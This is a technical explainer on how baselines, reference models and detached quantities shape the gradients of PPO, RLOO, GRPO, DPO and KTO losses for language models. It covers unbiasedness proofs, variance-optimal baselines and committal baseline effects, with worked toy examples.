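# What baselines and reference points do in preference and reinforcement learning losses for language models

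## What are baselines and reference points, and what does detaching them mean?

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then, in post-training, to give responses that do well by some measure. The measure may be a program that checks math answers, a second model that rates helpfulness, or people's choices between pairs of responses. Five common post-training methods are PPO (proximal policy optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), GRPO (group relative policy optimization), DPO (direct preference optimization) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization). Each minimizes a loss, a number that the training software computes from a batch of responses and differentiates to determine how to change the model's parameters.

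Each of these losses also contains a quantity used only for comparison, which the software treats as a constant when it differentiates. In PPO, RLOO and GRPO this is a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward that responses to the prompt ordinarily earn. In DPO it is the probability of the same response under a frozen *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this training began. KTO also uses a reference model, and adds a *reference point*, a number that tracks how far the model being trained has moved from the reference model.

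### Policies, scores and rewards

All five methods treat the language model as a *policy* π, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. PPO, RLOO and GRPO also need a reward R(x, y), a number for each response, and they train the model to raise the average reward of its responses.

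The *score* of a response is the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the model's parameters. A small step along it makes y more likely. The simplest training rule, REINFORCE, samples responses, multiplies each one's score by its reward, and averages:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

A baseline b is subtracted from the reward in this formula. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) multiplies the score by the *advantage*, R(x, y) − b(x), instead of the reward, to reduce the variance of the estimate.

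For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and can give only two answers, A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. At θ = 0, the answers are equally likely, the score of A is +0.5, and the score of B is −0.5. Let A earn reward 1 and B earn 0. Without a baseline, a sampled A contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the gradient and a sampled B contributes nothing, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a sampled A contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a sampled B contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the average is still 0.25. The average stays the same because scores average to zero under the policy that generated the samples, so any baseline chosen independently of the response drops out. The baseline does change the individual contributions, since only A contributes to the gradient without it, while A and B contribute equally with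 it.

DPO and KTO do without a reward function. DPO learns from pairs, in which somebody preferred a response y_w to another response y_l for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, connect such choices to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one response is σ of the difference between the two rewards. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, drop the pairing and ask only for a label on each response, desirable or undesirable. In both methods an *implied reward* stands in for the missing one:

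$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is positive when training has made the response more likely. DPO multiplies this log-ratio by a constant β, while KTO subtracts the reference point from it before multiplying by its own β.

### Where the responses come from

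Training is *on-policy* when the current policy generates the responses in the batch and *off-policy* when a different policy, the *behavior policy* μ, generates them. DPO and KTO normally train on a fixed dataset, so they start off-policy or soon become so.

PPO, RLOO and GRPO generate fresh responses during training, but these responses are often not quite on-policy. Han and Hu (2026) explain why in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Large systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical. In asynchronous training, the responses may also come from parameters that are several updates old.

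The standard correction multiplies each sample by its *importance ratio* ρ = π(y|x)/μ(y|x). For a whole response, this ratio is a product over tokens and can become very large. If every token's ratio were 1.01, the ratio for a thousand-token response would be about 21,000. Practitioners therefore clip or truncate the ratios, or apply them token by token. Han and Hu show that once the ratios are clipped or truncated, adding the same constant to every reward no longer leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

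The effect of a baseline depends heavily on where the data comes from. In the toy model, a baseline of 0.5 leaves the average gradient unchanged when the samples are on-policy. But if the samples come from a dataset in which nine in ten are B, and no importance ratios are used, the average gradient is 0.05 without the baseline and 0.25 with it.

The source of the training answers also matters by itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One sampled the answers from the starting model, the other from the current model, and both used the same rule for weighting them. The two performed similarly early in training, but the version with fresh samples did much better later, as one would expect if the starting model's answers become less and less like the current model's.

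### Detaching

Training software records the operations that lead from the parameters to the loss, then works backward through that record to compute derivatives. *Detaching* a quantity, or applying a *stop-gradient* to it, keeps its value in the loss but makes the software treat it as a constant, with a derivative of zero. For example, if sg(·) marks this operation, then θ · sg(θ) at θ = 3 has the value 9 and the derivative 3, whereas θ² has the same value but the derivative 6.

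*LaViDa-R1* (2026), a paper on multimodal diffusion language models, uses this notation to show how GRPO works in the purely on-policy case. There the importance ratio is π/sg(π), which always equals 1 but has gradient ∇π/π, the score. Because every ratio is 1 on a freshly sampled batch and the advantages within each group sum to zero by construction, the main part of GRPO's loss is exactly zero however good or bad the responses were. Its gradient is generally not zero. A loss with detached parts is designed to produce gradients, and its value need not measure anything.

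A detached value is treated as a constant only while a gradient is being computed, so it can still change during training. The software computes a new group mean for every prompt and a new reference point for every batch.

Some of these quantities need an explicit stop-gradient because they depend on trainable parameters. One is KTO's reference point z0, which in theory is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference model, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that model. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z0 by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. This calculation uses the current model, so gradients would flow through it without a stop-gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues add one for stability, so z0 only controls how quickly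 the loss saturates, that is, how quickly an example's gradient shrinks as the logistic function flattens.

The output of PPO's *value network*, a model that predicts the reward still to come, also needs to be detached in the policy loss. The network learns from its own loss, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) gives as half the squared difference between the network's prediction and the return that followed. If gradients from the policy loss also reached the network, they would change its predictions for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

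Other quantities are constants even without detaching. A frozen model's log-probabilities don't depend on any trainable parameters. The mean of a group's rewards is also a constant when the rewards come from an answer checker or a separate reward model. A better policy earns a higher mean, but only because it generates different responses, and the software does not differentiate through the sampling step.

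Many setups subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so the full reward is the reward model's output minus β log(π/π_ref). Ahmadian and colleagues use this form with RLOO. The reward then contains the current policy's log-probability, as does any mean of such rewards, so a programmer has to detach both or compute them without recording the operations for differentiation. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, describes a component that computes this KL term and has a "detach" option, which is on by default.

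### Where the detached number sits

The table gives each loss for one response (one token for PPO, one pair for DPO) and leaves out averaging and KL terms. The second-to-last column gives the weight that multiplies the score in a gradient descent step on the loss. A positive weight pushes the model toward the response, and a negative weight pushes it away.

| Method | Loss | Detached quantity | Weight on the score | Can the quantity flip the weight's sign? |
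|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $-\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t) A_t)$, with $A_t = R_t - V_t$ | $V_t$, the value network's prediction at token t | $\rho_t A_t$, or 0 where the clip takes effect | Yes |
| RLOO | $-(R_i - b_i)\log \pi(y_i)$ | $b_i$, the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt | $R_i - b_i$ | Yes |
| GRPO | $-\min(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}) A_i)$, with $A_i = (R_i - \bar R)/s$ | $\bar R$ and $s$, the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards | $\rho_{i,t} A_i$, or 0 where the clip takes effect | $\bar R$ can, $s$ cannot |
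| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$, with $m = \beta[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]$ | $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, inside each $r$ | $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ on $y_w$, $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ on $y_l$ | No |
| KTO | $-\lambda\sigma(u)$ if desirable, $-\lambda\sigma(-u)$ if undesirable, with $u = \beta[r(y) - z_0]$ | $z_0$, and $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside $r$ | $+\lambda\beta\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ if desirable, the same with a minus sign if undesirable | No |

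In its simplest form, PPO's advantage is the return from token t onward minus the value network's prediction at t. Implementations usually also use the network's predictions at later tokens. Because this network is typically about as large as the policy, *DeepSeekMath* introduces GRPO, which replaces the network's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

The last two columns follow from a single rule. Each loss depends on the parameters only through the log-probabilities of the responses or tokens in the batch. By the chain rule, the update is therefore a sum of weights times scores:

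$$-\nabla L = \sum_i w_i\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi(y_i \mid x)}$$

A detached number contributes no derivative of its own, so it can affect training only by changing the weights w_i.

Several papers use this form under different names. *DeepSeekMath* calls the weight a "gradient coefficient" and derives it for several methods, including supervised fine-tuning, where it is always 1. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) splits the same expression into four factors, one of which is the advantage. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) prefer "policy weights" to "advantages" because the weights now in use rarely match the classical definition of an advantage.

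By the same rule, a detached number c that is only added to a loss has no effect on training, because it doesn't appear in the gradient. For example, KTO's published loss is λ_y − v(x, y), and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative and can be removed. A baseline b does affect the gradient, because it is subtracted from R before the multiplication by log π, as in (R − b) log π, rather than afterwards, as in R log π − b.

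### Sign and size

Suppose four responses to one prompt have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With no baseline, all four weights are positive, and the update pushes toward every response, including the worst. Subtracting the group mean, 0.6, changes the weights to +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. If a value network supplies the baseline instead, a small error in its prediction determines whether training pushes toward the second response or away from it. The response's weight is +0.05 if the network predicts 0.55, and −0.05 if it predicts 0.65.

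(The sign of a weight is a statement about one term in the sum. Responses share parameters and their probabilities sum to one, so a response with a small positive weight can still become less likely when others have larger ones.)

In PPO and GRPO, the baseline also affects clipping. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above the upper bound, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ratio falls below the lower bound. A baseline that flips the advantage's sign therefore also changes which bound applies. How much this matters depends on the setup. Ahmadian and colleagues found the clip active less than 5% of the time in their experiments with human-preference rewards.

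Nothing comparable can happen in DPO, because the weight is β times a logistic function and so always lies between 0 and β. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and m is zero. Without the reference model in the formula, the weight depends on the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses. It is 0.073 if the log-probability of y_w is 10 lower than that of y_l, and 0.027 if it is 10 higher. In all three cases the update pushes toward y_w and away from y_l. In KTO, the label determines the sign, and z0 determines where the weight is largest. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the weight peaks at 0.025 when the implied reward equals z0, and falls to about 0.0007 when the two are 50 apart in either direction.

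A baseline is part of the factor that multiplies the log-probability, so changing the baseline can change that factor's sign. The reference quantities in DPO and KTO instead shift the input of a monotonic function, so they can change how steep the function is at that input but not whether it rises or falls.

The size of each example's gradient matters because an update is a sum over many examples, and changing the relative sizes of the terms changes the direction of the sum. An example whose weight has shrunk nearly to zero is effectively removed from the dataset.

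The distinction also depends on where a term appears in the formula. The same frozen reference model that can never flip the sign of a weight in DPO can do so in GRPO, where it enters through a KL term. *DeepSeekMath* derives the full weight on a token as the advantage plus β(π_ref/π − 1), with β = 0.04 in its main training run. If a token has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the second part is +0.36, so the token is pushed up even when its advantage is mildly negative.

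### Testing for presence and for value

A method may work because the detached quantity is present or because it takes a particular value. To investigate which, an experimenter can set the quantity to zero, set it to some other constant, or keep it but estimate it differently. Setting it to zero looks like a test of whether its presence matters, while the other two look like tests of whether its value matters.

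For a baseline, the first test is a special case of the second, because removing the baseline means setting b = 0. That is still a choice of baseline, and its effect depends on where the reward designer put zero. If correct answers earn +1, wrong answers earn −1, and there is no baseline, the weights are +1 and −1. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the baseline is 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. The second setup halves every weight of the first, for any prompt and any data, so under plain gradient steps doubling its learning rate makes the two identical. In general, training without a baseline on rewards aR + c, with a > 0, is the same as training on R with a baseline of −c/a, up to the factor a.

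A baseline is easy to miss when it is built into the reward values. Decugis and colleagues tabulate the total positive and negative weight that different methods place on a prompt, where the model answers a share p correctly and q = 1 − p incorrectly. For a constant baseline C they give (1 − C)p and Cq, and for REINFORCE without a baseline they give p and q. The table assumes rewards of 1 and 0, so the no-baseline entry should be p and 0, as their own formula gives at C = 0. The weights p and q are correct for rewards of +1 and −1. Their caption allows for other reward ranges "with a multiplier", but converting 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 also requires subtracting a constant, which is a baseline.

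With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of zero, wrong answers have no weight, so the method only imitates its successes. *DeepSeekMath* compared essentially this method, called Online RFT, with GRPO and found that GRPO did better, which it credits to GRPO's graded positive and negative weights. That may well be right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the baseline, because Online RFT took its rewards from a rule while GRPO used a trained reward model, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

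Replacing a group mean with a constant also removes the adjustment to each prompt. On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, a constant baseline of 0.5 puts a total weight of 0.45 on the successes and 0.05 on the failures, while the group mean puts 0.09 on each. Adding a constant to every reward changes these weights under a fixed baseline but not under the group mean, which shifts by the same amount.

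Changing how the baseline is estimated can have just as drastic an effect. Some methods use the group's median reward instead of the mean. Decugis and colleagues show that when rewards are 1 or 0, the median is 0 on prompts the model usually fails and 1 on prompts it usually solves. The model then learns only from its successes on the hard prompts and only from its failures on the easy ones.

In both DPO and KTO, removing a reference term can also be described as setting it to zero. Deleting the reference model from DPO's loss is equivalent to using a reference model that finds both responses equally likely. Setting KTO's z0 to zero is equivalent to assuming that the policy has not moved from the reference model, which is exactly true at the first step of training and less true as training goes on. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z0, so that the reference point stayed at zero instead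 of being able to rise during training, scores on two reasoning benchmarks fell by about four points.

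## Why does a baseline leave the expected gradient unchanged, and which value gives the least variance?

In on-policy training, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the scores (the gradients of the log-probabilities) average to zero. The baseline does affect the variance of the individual contributions, and the value that minimizes it is usually not the mean reward.

### The expected score is zero

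Write s(y) for the score, ∇ log π(y|x). The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function, so s(y) = ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x). Averaging over responses drawn from π multiplies each score by π(y|x), which cancels the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y|x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

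The probabilities add up to 1 at every setting of the parameters, so their sum has no gradient.

Subtracting b from the reward subtracts b·s(y) from each sample's contribution to the gradient. If b is independent of y given the prompt, the average of b·s(y) is the average of b times the average score, which is zero. So b can be random, vary between prompts, or predict the reward badly without changing the expected gradient. Weaver and Tao, in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001), point out that an earlier analysis warned of a bias proportional to the gap between the baseline and the average reward. The constant of proportionality in that analysis is a sum of expected scores, so it is zero.

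The argument also works one token at a time, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Given the prompt and the tokens before position t, the score of token t averages to zero, so the baseline for token t can depend on anything that comes before it. PPO's value network can therefore take the partial response up to token t − 1 as input without biasing the gradient, but its input must not include token t.

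### What breaks when the baseline depends on the response

If b is a function of the response it is subtracted from, the average no longer splits into a product, and the expected update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(y) - b(y))\,s(y)\big] = \nabla J - \sum_y b(y)\,\nabla\pi(y|x)$$

The last sum is the gradient of the average baseline, with b(y) in the role of a reward. In other words, training now climbs R − b(y) instead of R. Suppose b(y) comes from a network that reads the finished response and predicts its reward perfectly. Every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing. If the network instead mistakes length for quality, training penalizes length. (Some dependence is harmless. GRPO's group mean contains the response's own reward, but on-policy this only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor.)

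*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests what happens when a response's baseline depends on that same response. Its method, POISE, predicts the reward with a small linear model that reads the policy's internal activations, including those from the response's reasoning. To keep the gradient unbiased, POISE samples two responses per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 50.1 on average over seven math benchmarks. A biased version, which sampled one response per prompt and computed the baseline from that response's own activations, scored 40.7. A closer comparison is a third run that also sampled one response per prompt but read only the prompt's activations. It scored 47.5, about seven points more than the biased version, even though its baseline had less information about the response. The biased version still improved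 substantially on the model's score of 25.8 before training.

The proof can also fail for a constant b if another factor multiplies the score. GRPO's original loss divides each response's term by its length |y|. The average of s(y)/|y| is ∇E[1/|y|], which is generally not zero because changing the parameters can change response lengths. A positive constant baseline then adds a push toward longer responses, unrelated to the reward.

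### The variance as a function of b

A gradient has one component per parameter, and its variance here means the sum of the components' variances. For a single response sampled for a given prompt, this is

$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

where ‖s‖² is the squared length of the score vector. The second term doesn't contain b. Expanding the first gives E[R²‖s‖²] − 2b E[R‖s‖²] + b² E[‖s‖²], a parabola in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

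$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

Weaver and Tao's condition for the optimum has this solution when each action earns a single immediate reward. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat baselines more generally as control variates, a standard statistical technique that subtracts a quantity with a known average to cancel some of the noise.

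The optimum is an average of rewards in which each response counts in proportion to its squared score. A response with a large score moves the parameters a lot, so whatever remains of its reward after the subtraction does the most damage, and b has to fit those responses best. Completing the square shows the cost of any other choice:

$$V(b) = V(b^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

If b is itself a noisy estimate, independent of the response, the variance rises by a further E[‖s‖²]·Var(b).

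The optimal baseline b* equals the mean reward plus Cov(R, ‖s‖²)/E[‖s‖²], so the mean is optimal only when reward and squared score are uncorrelated. Han and Hu doubt that they are uncorrelated for language models, because the squared score grows with response length, which tends to correlate with reward. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) had already noted that the mean is not the best constant baseline.

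### A case where the mean is worse than nothing

Take the two-answer model again. A earns 1 and has probability p, B earns 0, and the single parameter is the difference between their logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities). The score of A is 1 − p and the score of B is −p. A sampled A contributes (1 − b)(1 − p) and a sampled B contributes bp, so the mean gradient is

$$p(1-b)(1-p) + (1-p)bp = p(1-p)$$

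for every b. The two contributions differ by 1 − p − b, which makes the variance p(1 − p)(b − (1 − p))². It reaches zero at b = 1 − p. At p = 0.9:

| Baseline | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Mean gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (the mean reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (the optimum) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The usual baseline, b = 0.9, gives 64 times the variance of no baseline, so it needs 64 times as many independent samples to estimate the gradient equally well. This is because B is rare and its score is nine times as large as A's, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the one sample in ten that is B. With b = 0.1, a sample of either answer gives the exact expected gradient, so the variance is zero.

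Peter Dayan found this optimum for two-action problems in 1990. Weaver and Tao give his formula, which is the mean reward with the two actions' probabilities swapped, and report that it worked better than the mean reward as a baseline in his experiments.

The mean gives lower variance than no baseline whenever b* is more than half the mean reward. In the two-answer model, this holds for p below 2/3. For rewards of 1 and 0 in general, it holds when the average squared score of failures is less than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times that of successes. At p = 0.9 this limit is 11, while the ratio in the two-answer model is 81. In a long response, however, the squared score builds up over many tokens, so one unlikely token can't dominate it so completely. If squared score were simply proportional to length, wrong answers would have to be more than 11 times as long as right ones before the mean did worse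 than no baseline at p = 0.9, or 3 times as long at p = 0.5. The mean is therefore probably an improvement on most prompts, though not the best baseline available.

### How the mean came to be called optimal

Papers on language models often describe the expected reward as the baseline that minimizes variance. Mishra and colleagues do so without qualification, while *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* calls it "near-optimal".

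Weaver and Tao proved a similar result for an agent that acts forever and collects a reward at every step. For such an agent, the optimal constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, goes to 1. In that limit, each action's score multiplies a sum over so many later rewards that the action's own effect on the sum is small compared with the contribution of the average reward. In their simulation of a three-state system, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to very nearly the average at 0.99. The limit doesn't apply to a language model, because its response ends and usually earns one reward.

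Other derivations reach the mean by leaving out the score. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) minimizes the variance of the objective, meaning the importance-weighted reward after subtraction, instead of the variance of the gradient. Without the scores, every on-policy response counts equally, and the best baseline is E[R]. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) derives an upper bound on gradient variance from the baseline's mean squared error and treats reducing that error as equivalent to reducing the variance. But reducing an upper bound doesn't necessarily reduce the variance itself. In the table above, the baseline of 0.9 has no error as an estimate of the expected reward, yet it has the highest variance. The argument does hold for noise in the estimate, which adds variance wherever the baseline is centered.

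### Approximating the optimum in language models

Computing b* directly requires a separate gradient norm for each response, but training software normally computes only the gradient of the whole batch. *DORA* (2026), a paper on a system for asynchronous training, calls the correction term generally impractical for this reason. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) does give an estimator that uses the norms themselves, together with squared importance ratios for off-policy samples. Most other work uses a substitute that takes less computation.

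The simplest substitute for the squared score is response length. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a method called OPO, which assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and that their norms follow the same distribution. The squared score is then proportional to the number of tokens, and the optimal baseline becomes a length-weighted mean of the rewards. If a correct response with reward 1 has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one with reward 0 has 3,000, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the unweighted mean of 0.5, and the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

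*LegalOne* (2026), a report on a family of models for legal reasoning, uses a similar average over all the tokens in a batch, but for a different reason. It argues that the plain mean penalizes long wrong responses too heavily and rewards long right ones too much. With an independent baseline and no length normalization in the loss, this can't be an effect on the expected gradient, because the expected score is zero. The effect could still occur in individual updates or come from some other feature of the loss.

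Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, reject length as a stand-in. They found that responses of the same length had widely varying squared scores, and that within a group the longer responses could have the smaller ones. Their own substitute uses the probabilities that the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the squared norm of the gradient with respect to the logits at position t. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.02 for the common token and 1.62 for the rare one, which is exactly twice their squared scores in the example above. Confident tokens count for almost nothing.

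Li and colleagues build two baselines from these numbers. The sequence-level baseline is a mean of the group's rewards, with each reward weighted by the sum of the numbers over its response. The token-level baseline uses the sum only up to position t, so it changes during the response. Its derivation assumes that gradients at different positions in a response point in similar directions, whereas OPO's assumes that they are orthogonal. The token-level derivation also assumes that the numbers after position t have similar sums across responses to the same prompt.

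In practice, both OPO and the token baseline include the response's own reward and weight in the average. This only rescales the expected gradient if the average is a plain group mean. With a weighted mean, it can also change the gradient's direction, because the response's own weight affects the baseline. Li and colleagues consider this bias negligible because it shrinks as 1/N for a group of N responses. Their argument is stronger for N = 16 than for N = 4.

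### Did lower variance bring better results?

Hao and colleagues compared OPO with on-policy GRPO, starting both from the same fine-tuned model and sampling eight responses per question. Accuracy on single attempts barely differed. OPO scored 95.3% against GRPO's 95.1% on MATH-500, 68.5% against 68.0% on AIME 2024, and 50.0% against 50.2% on AIME 2025 (all three are sets of competition-style math problems). OPO's largest gain was in the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem at least once in 16 attempts, 85.3% against 81.3%, but on a 30-problem test that is a little over one problem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and OPO doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. Hao and colleagues did not report the variance of the gradient, so it is unclear whether OPO reduced it.

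Li and colleagues found larger differences. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems, fully on-policy, with 16 responses per prompt, and reported the highest accuracy that each method reached during training:

| Method | Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group mean | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | mean of the other responses | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
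| OPO | length-weighted mean | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Sequence-level optimum | mean weighted by estimated squared score | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Token-level optimum | the same, recomputed at each token | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

RLOO is the best comparison here because it uses a plain mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All three weighted baselines beat it on every test. The token baseline also came first in a second setting, where a 7-billion-parameter model could run Python code while solving problems. In that setting, it scored 41.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 25.0 for RLOO.

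Much of this gap comes from training collapse. With the other baselines, the gradient norm eventually surged and accuracy fell, while the token baseline kept both steady. A method's peak score therefore depends partly on how long it trained before collapsing. Li and colleagues also plot a variance estimate that rises before collapse and stays low for the token baseline. That estimate multiplies each squared advantage by the same approximate squared score that they use to construct their baselines, so it favors those baselines by design. The gradient norm doesn't have this bias, so its steadiness is better evidence.

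Still, baselines closer to the theoretical optimum didn't reliably do better. By Li and colleagues' analysis, length is a poor substitute for the squared score, and using it made training collapse sooner. Yet across the two settings, OPO reached a higher peak than their sequence-level optimum on five of eight tests. Their experiment with group size suggests that reducing variance further eventually stops helping. With the token baseline, groups of 4 did about as well as groups of 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens. If noise had still been limiting the runs with 4 responses, the larger groups should have done clearly better.

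The results for POISE are similarly mixed. Their variance estimate, which doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, is computed from the running averages of the gradient and its square kept by the Adam optimizer. On Qwen3-4B, with two responses per prompt for both methods, POISE had lower variance than RLOO throughout training and a higher average score over 17 benchmarks, 58.1 against 56.4. POISE's baseline is an estimate of the mean reward, as RLOO's is, so its improvement over RLOO comes from a less noisy estimate rather than a better target. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO run with eight responses per prompt, had the highest variance of the three, even after a correction for its scaling, and still scored slightly above RLOO, at 56.8. DAPO also differs from RLOO in other ways, including how it selects prompts.

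Some of DAPO's extra noise has little to do with its baseline and comes from differences in gradients between prompts. No baseline can remove this variation, because a baseline leaves each prompt's expected gradient unchanged. For a fixed total number of responses, sampling more per prompt gives a more accurate mean but requires using fewer prompts, which increases this part of the variance and can make the overall gradient noisier. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests this effect separately by holding the baselines fixed and comparing one response per prompt with eight responses per prompt on an eighth as many prompts. The version with fewer prompts had higher variance at every checkpoint.

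## Why can baselines with the same expected gradient lead to different policies?

The expected gradient averages over all the responses the model might sample, but each update uses only the responses it did sample. The updated policy then generates the next batch, so chance differences in early samples can compound over training. The baseline affects how strongly they compound.

Take the two-answer model at a point where A, which earns 1, has probability 0.1 and B, which earns 0, has probability 0.9. The variance is a parabola in b, with its minimum here at 0.9. The baselines −1 and 2.8 are equally far from that minimum, so they give the same variance as well as the same mean:

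| Baseline | Contribution of A (1 sample in 10) | Contribution of B (9 in 10) | Mean gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.80 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 2.8 | −1.62 | +0.28 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

A positive contribution makes A more likely. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so the model reinforces whatever it samples. Nine times in ten it samples B, which makes B even more likely next time. The average update still favors A, but only because the rare samples of A produce large updates toward it. With a baseline of 2.8, both rewards are below the baseline, so the model makes whatever it samples less likely. It usually samples B, so most updates improve the policy, but one time in ten it samples A and takes a large step in the wrong direction.

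### Committal and non-committal baselines

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls the first pattern *committal* and the second *non-committal*. It studies both mainly in bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options, called arms, and receives a reward. To rule out variance as an explanation, it compares the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε, where b* is the minimum-variance baseline for the current policy.

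Most of their results concern the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the policy's probabilities change, not how much its parameters do. For a policy with one logit per arm, the rule is simple. After sampling arm a, the agent adds

$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

to that arm's logit, where α is the step size, and leaves the other logits alone. An ordinary gradient step shrinks as the sampled arm's probability approaches 1, because the score shrinks. A natural gradient step never falls below α|r(a) − b|.

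In their main example, three arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy puts about 88% of its probability on the worst arm and 0.6% on the best. With ε = −1/2, some runs quickly settled on the second-best arm and stayed there. With ε = +1/2, all 15 runs found the best arm, although the variance formula gives both baselines the same variance at any given policy. Some runs with b* itself also ended on the second-best arm. With the mean reward as the baseline, every run reached the best arm, but slowly.

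In a simpler bandit, where two arms give rewards of 1 and 0, a negative constant baseline b can leave the agent permanently stuck on the worse arm. Each time the agent samples that arm, the logit difference moves toward it by at least α|b|, so a run of such samples makes the better arm's probability p shrink exponentially. The chance of sampling the worse arm forever is the product of 1 − p over all steps, and Chung and colleagues prove that p shrinks fast enough for this product to be positive. In simulations with b = −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm, with more failures at larger step sizes.

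They also prove that the sign of ε matters in this bandit. If ε is below −1, the agent can converge to the worse arm. If it is between −1 and 1, the agent converges to the better arm. If it is 1 or more, the preference for the better arm eventually passes any threshold, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it stays above it.

### When the lowest variance is the wrong target

Chung and colleagues prove a stronger result for the three-armed bandit with noise-free rewards, a fixed step size and equal starting probabilities. The natural gradient with the minimum-variance baseline converges to a suboptimal arm with positive probability. Any constant baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance.

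The minimum-variance baseline starts at about 0.57, below the second arm's reward of 0.7, so sampling the second arm reinforces it. As that arm becomes more likely, the baseline falls toward 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, and the second arm's advantage grows. A baseline of 0.85 avoids this because only the best arm has a positive advantage, and every sample of any arm makes the best arm more likely.

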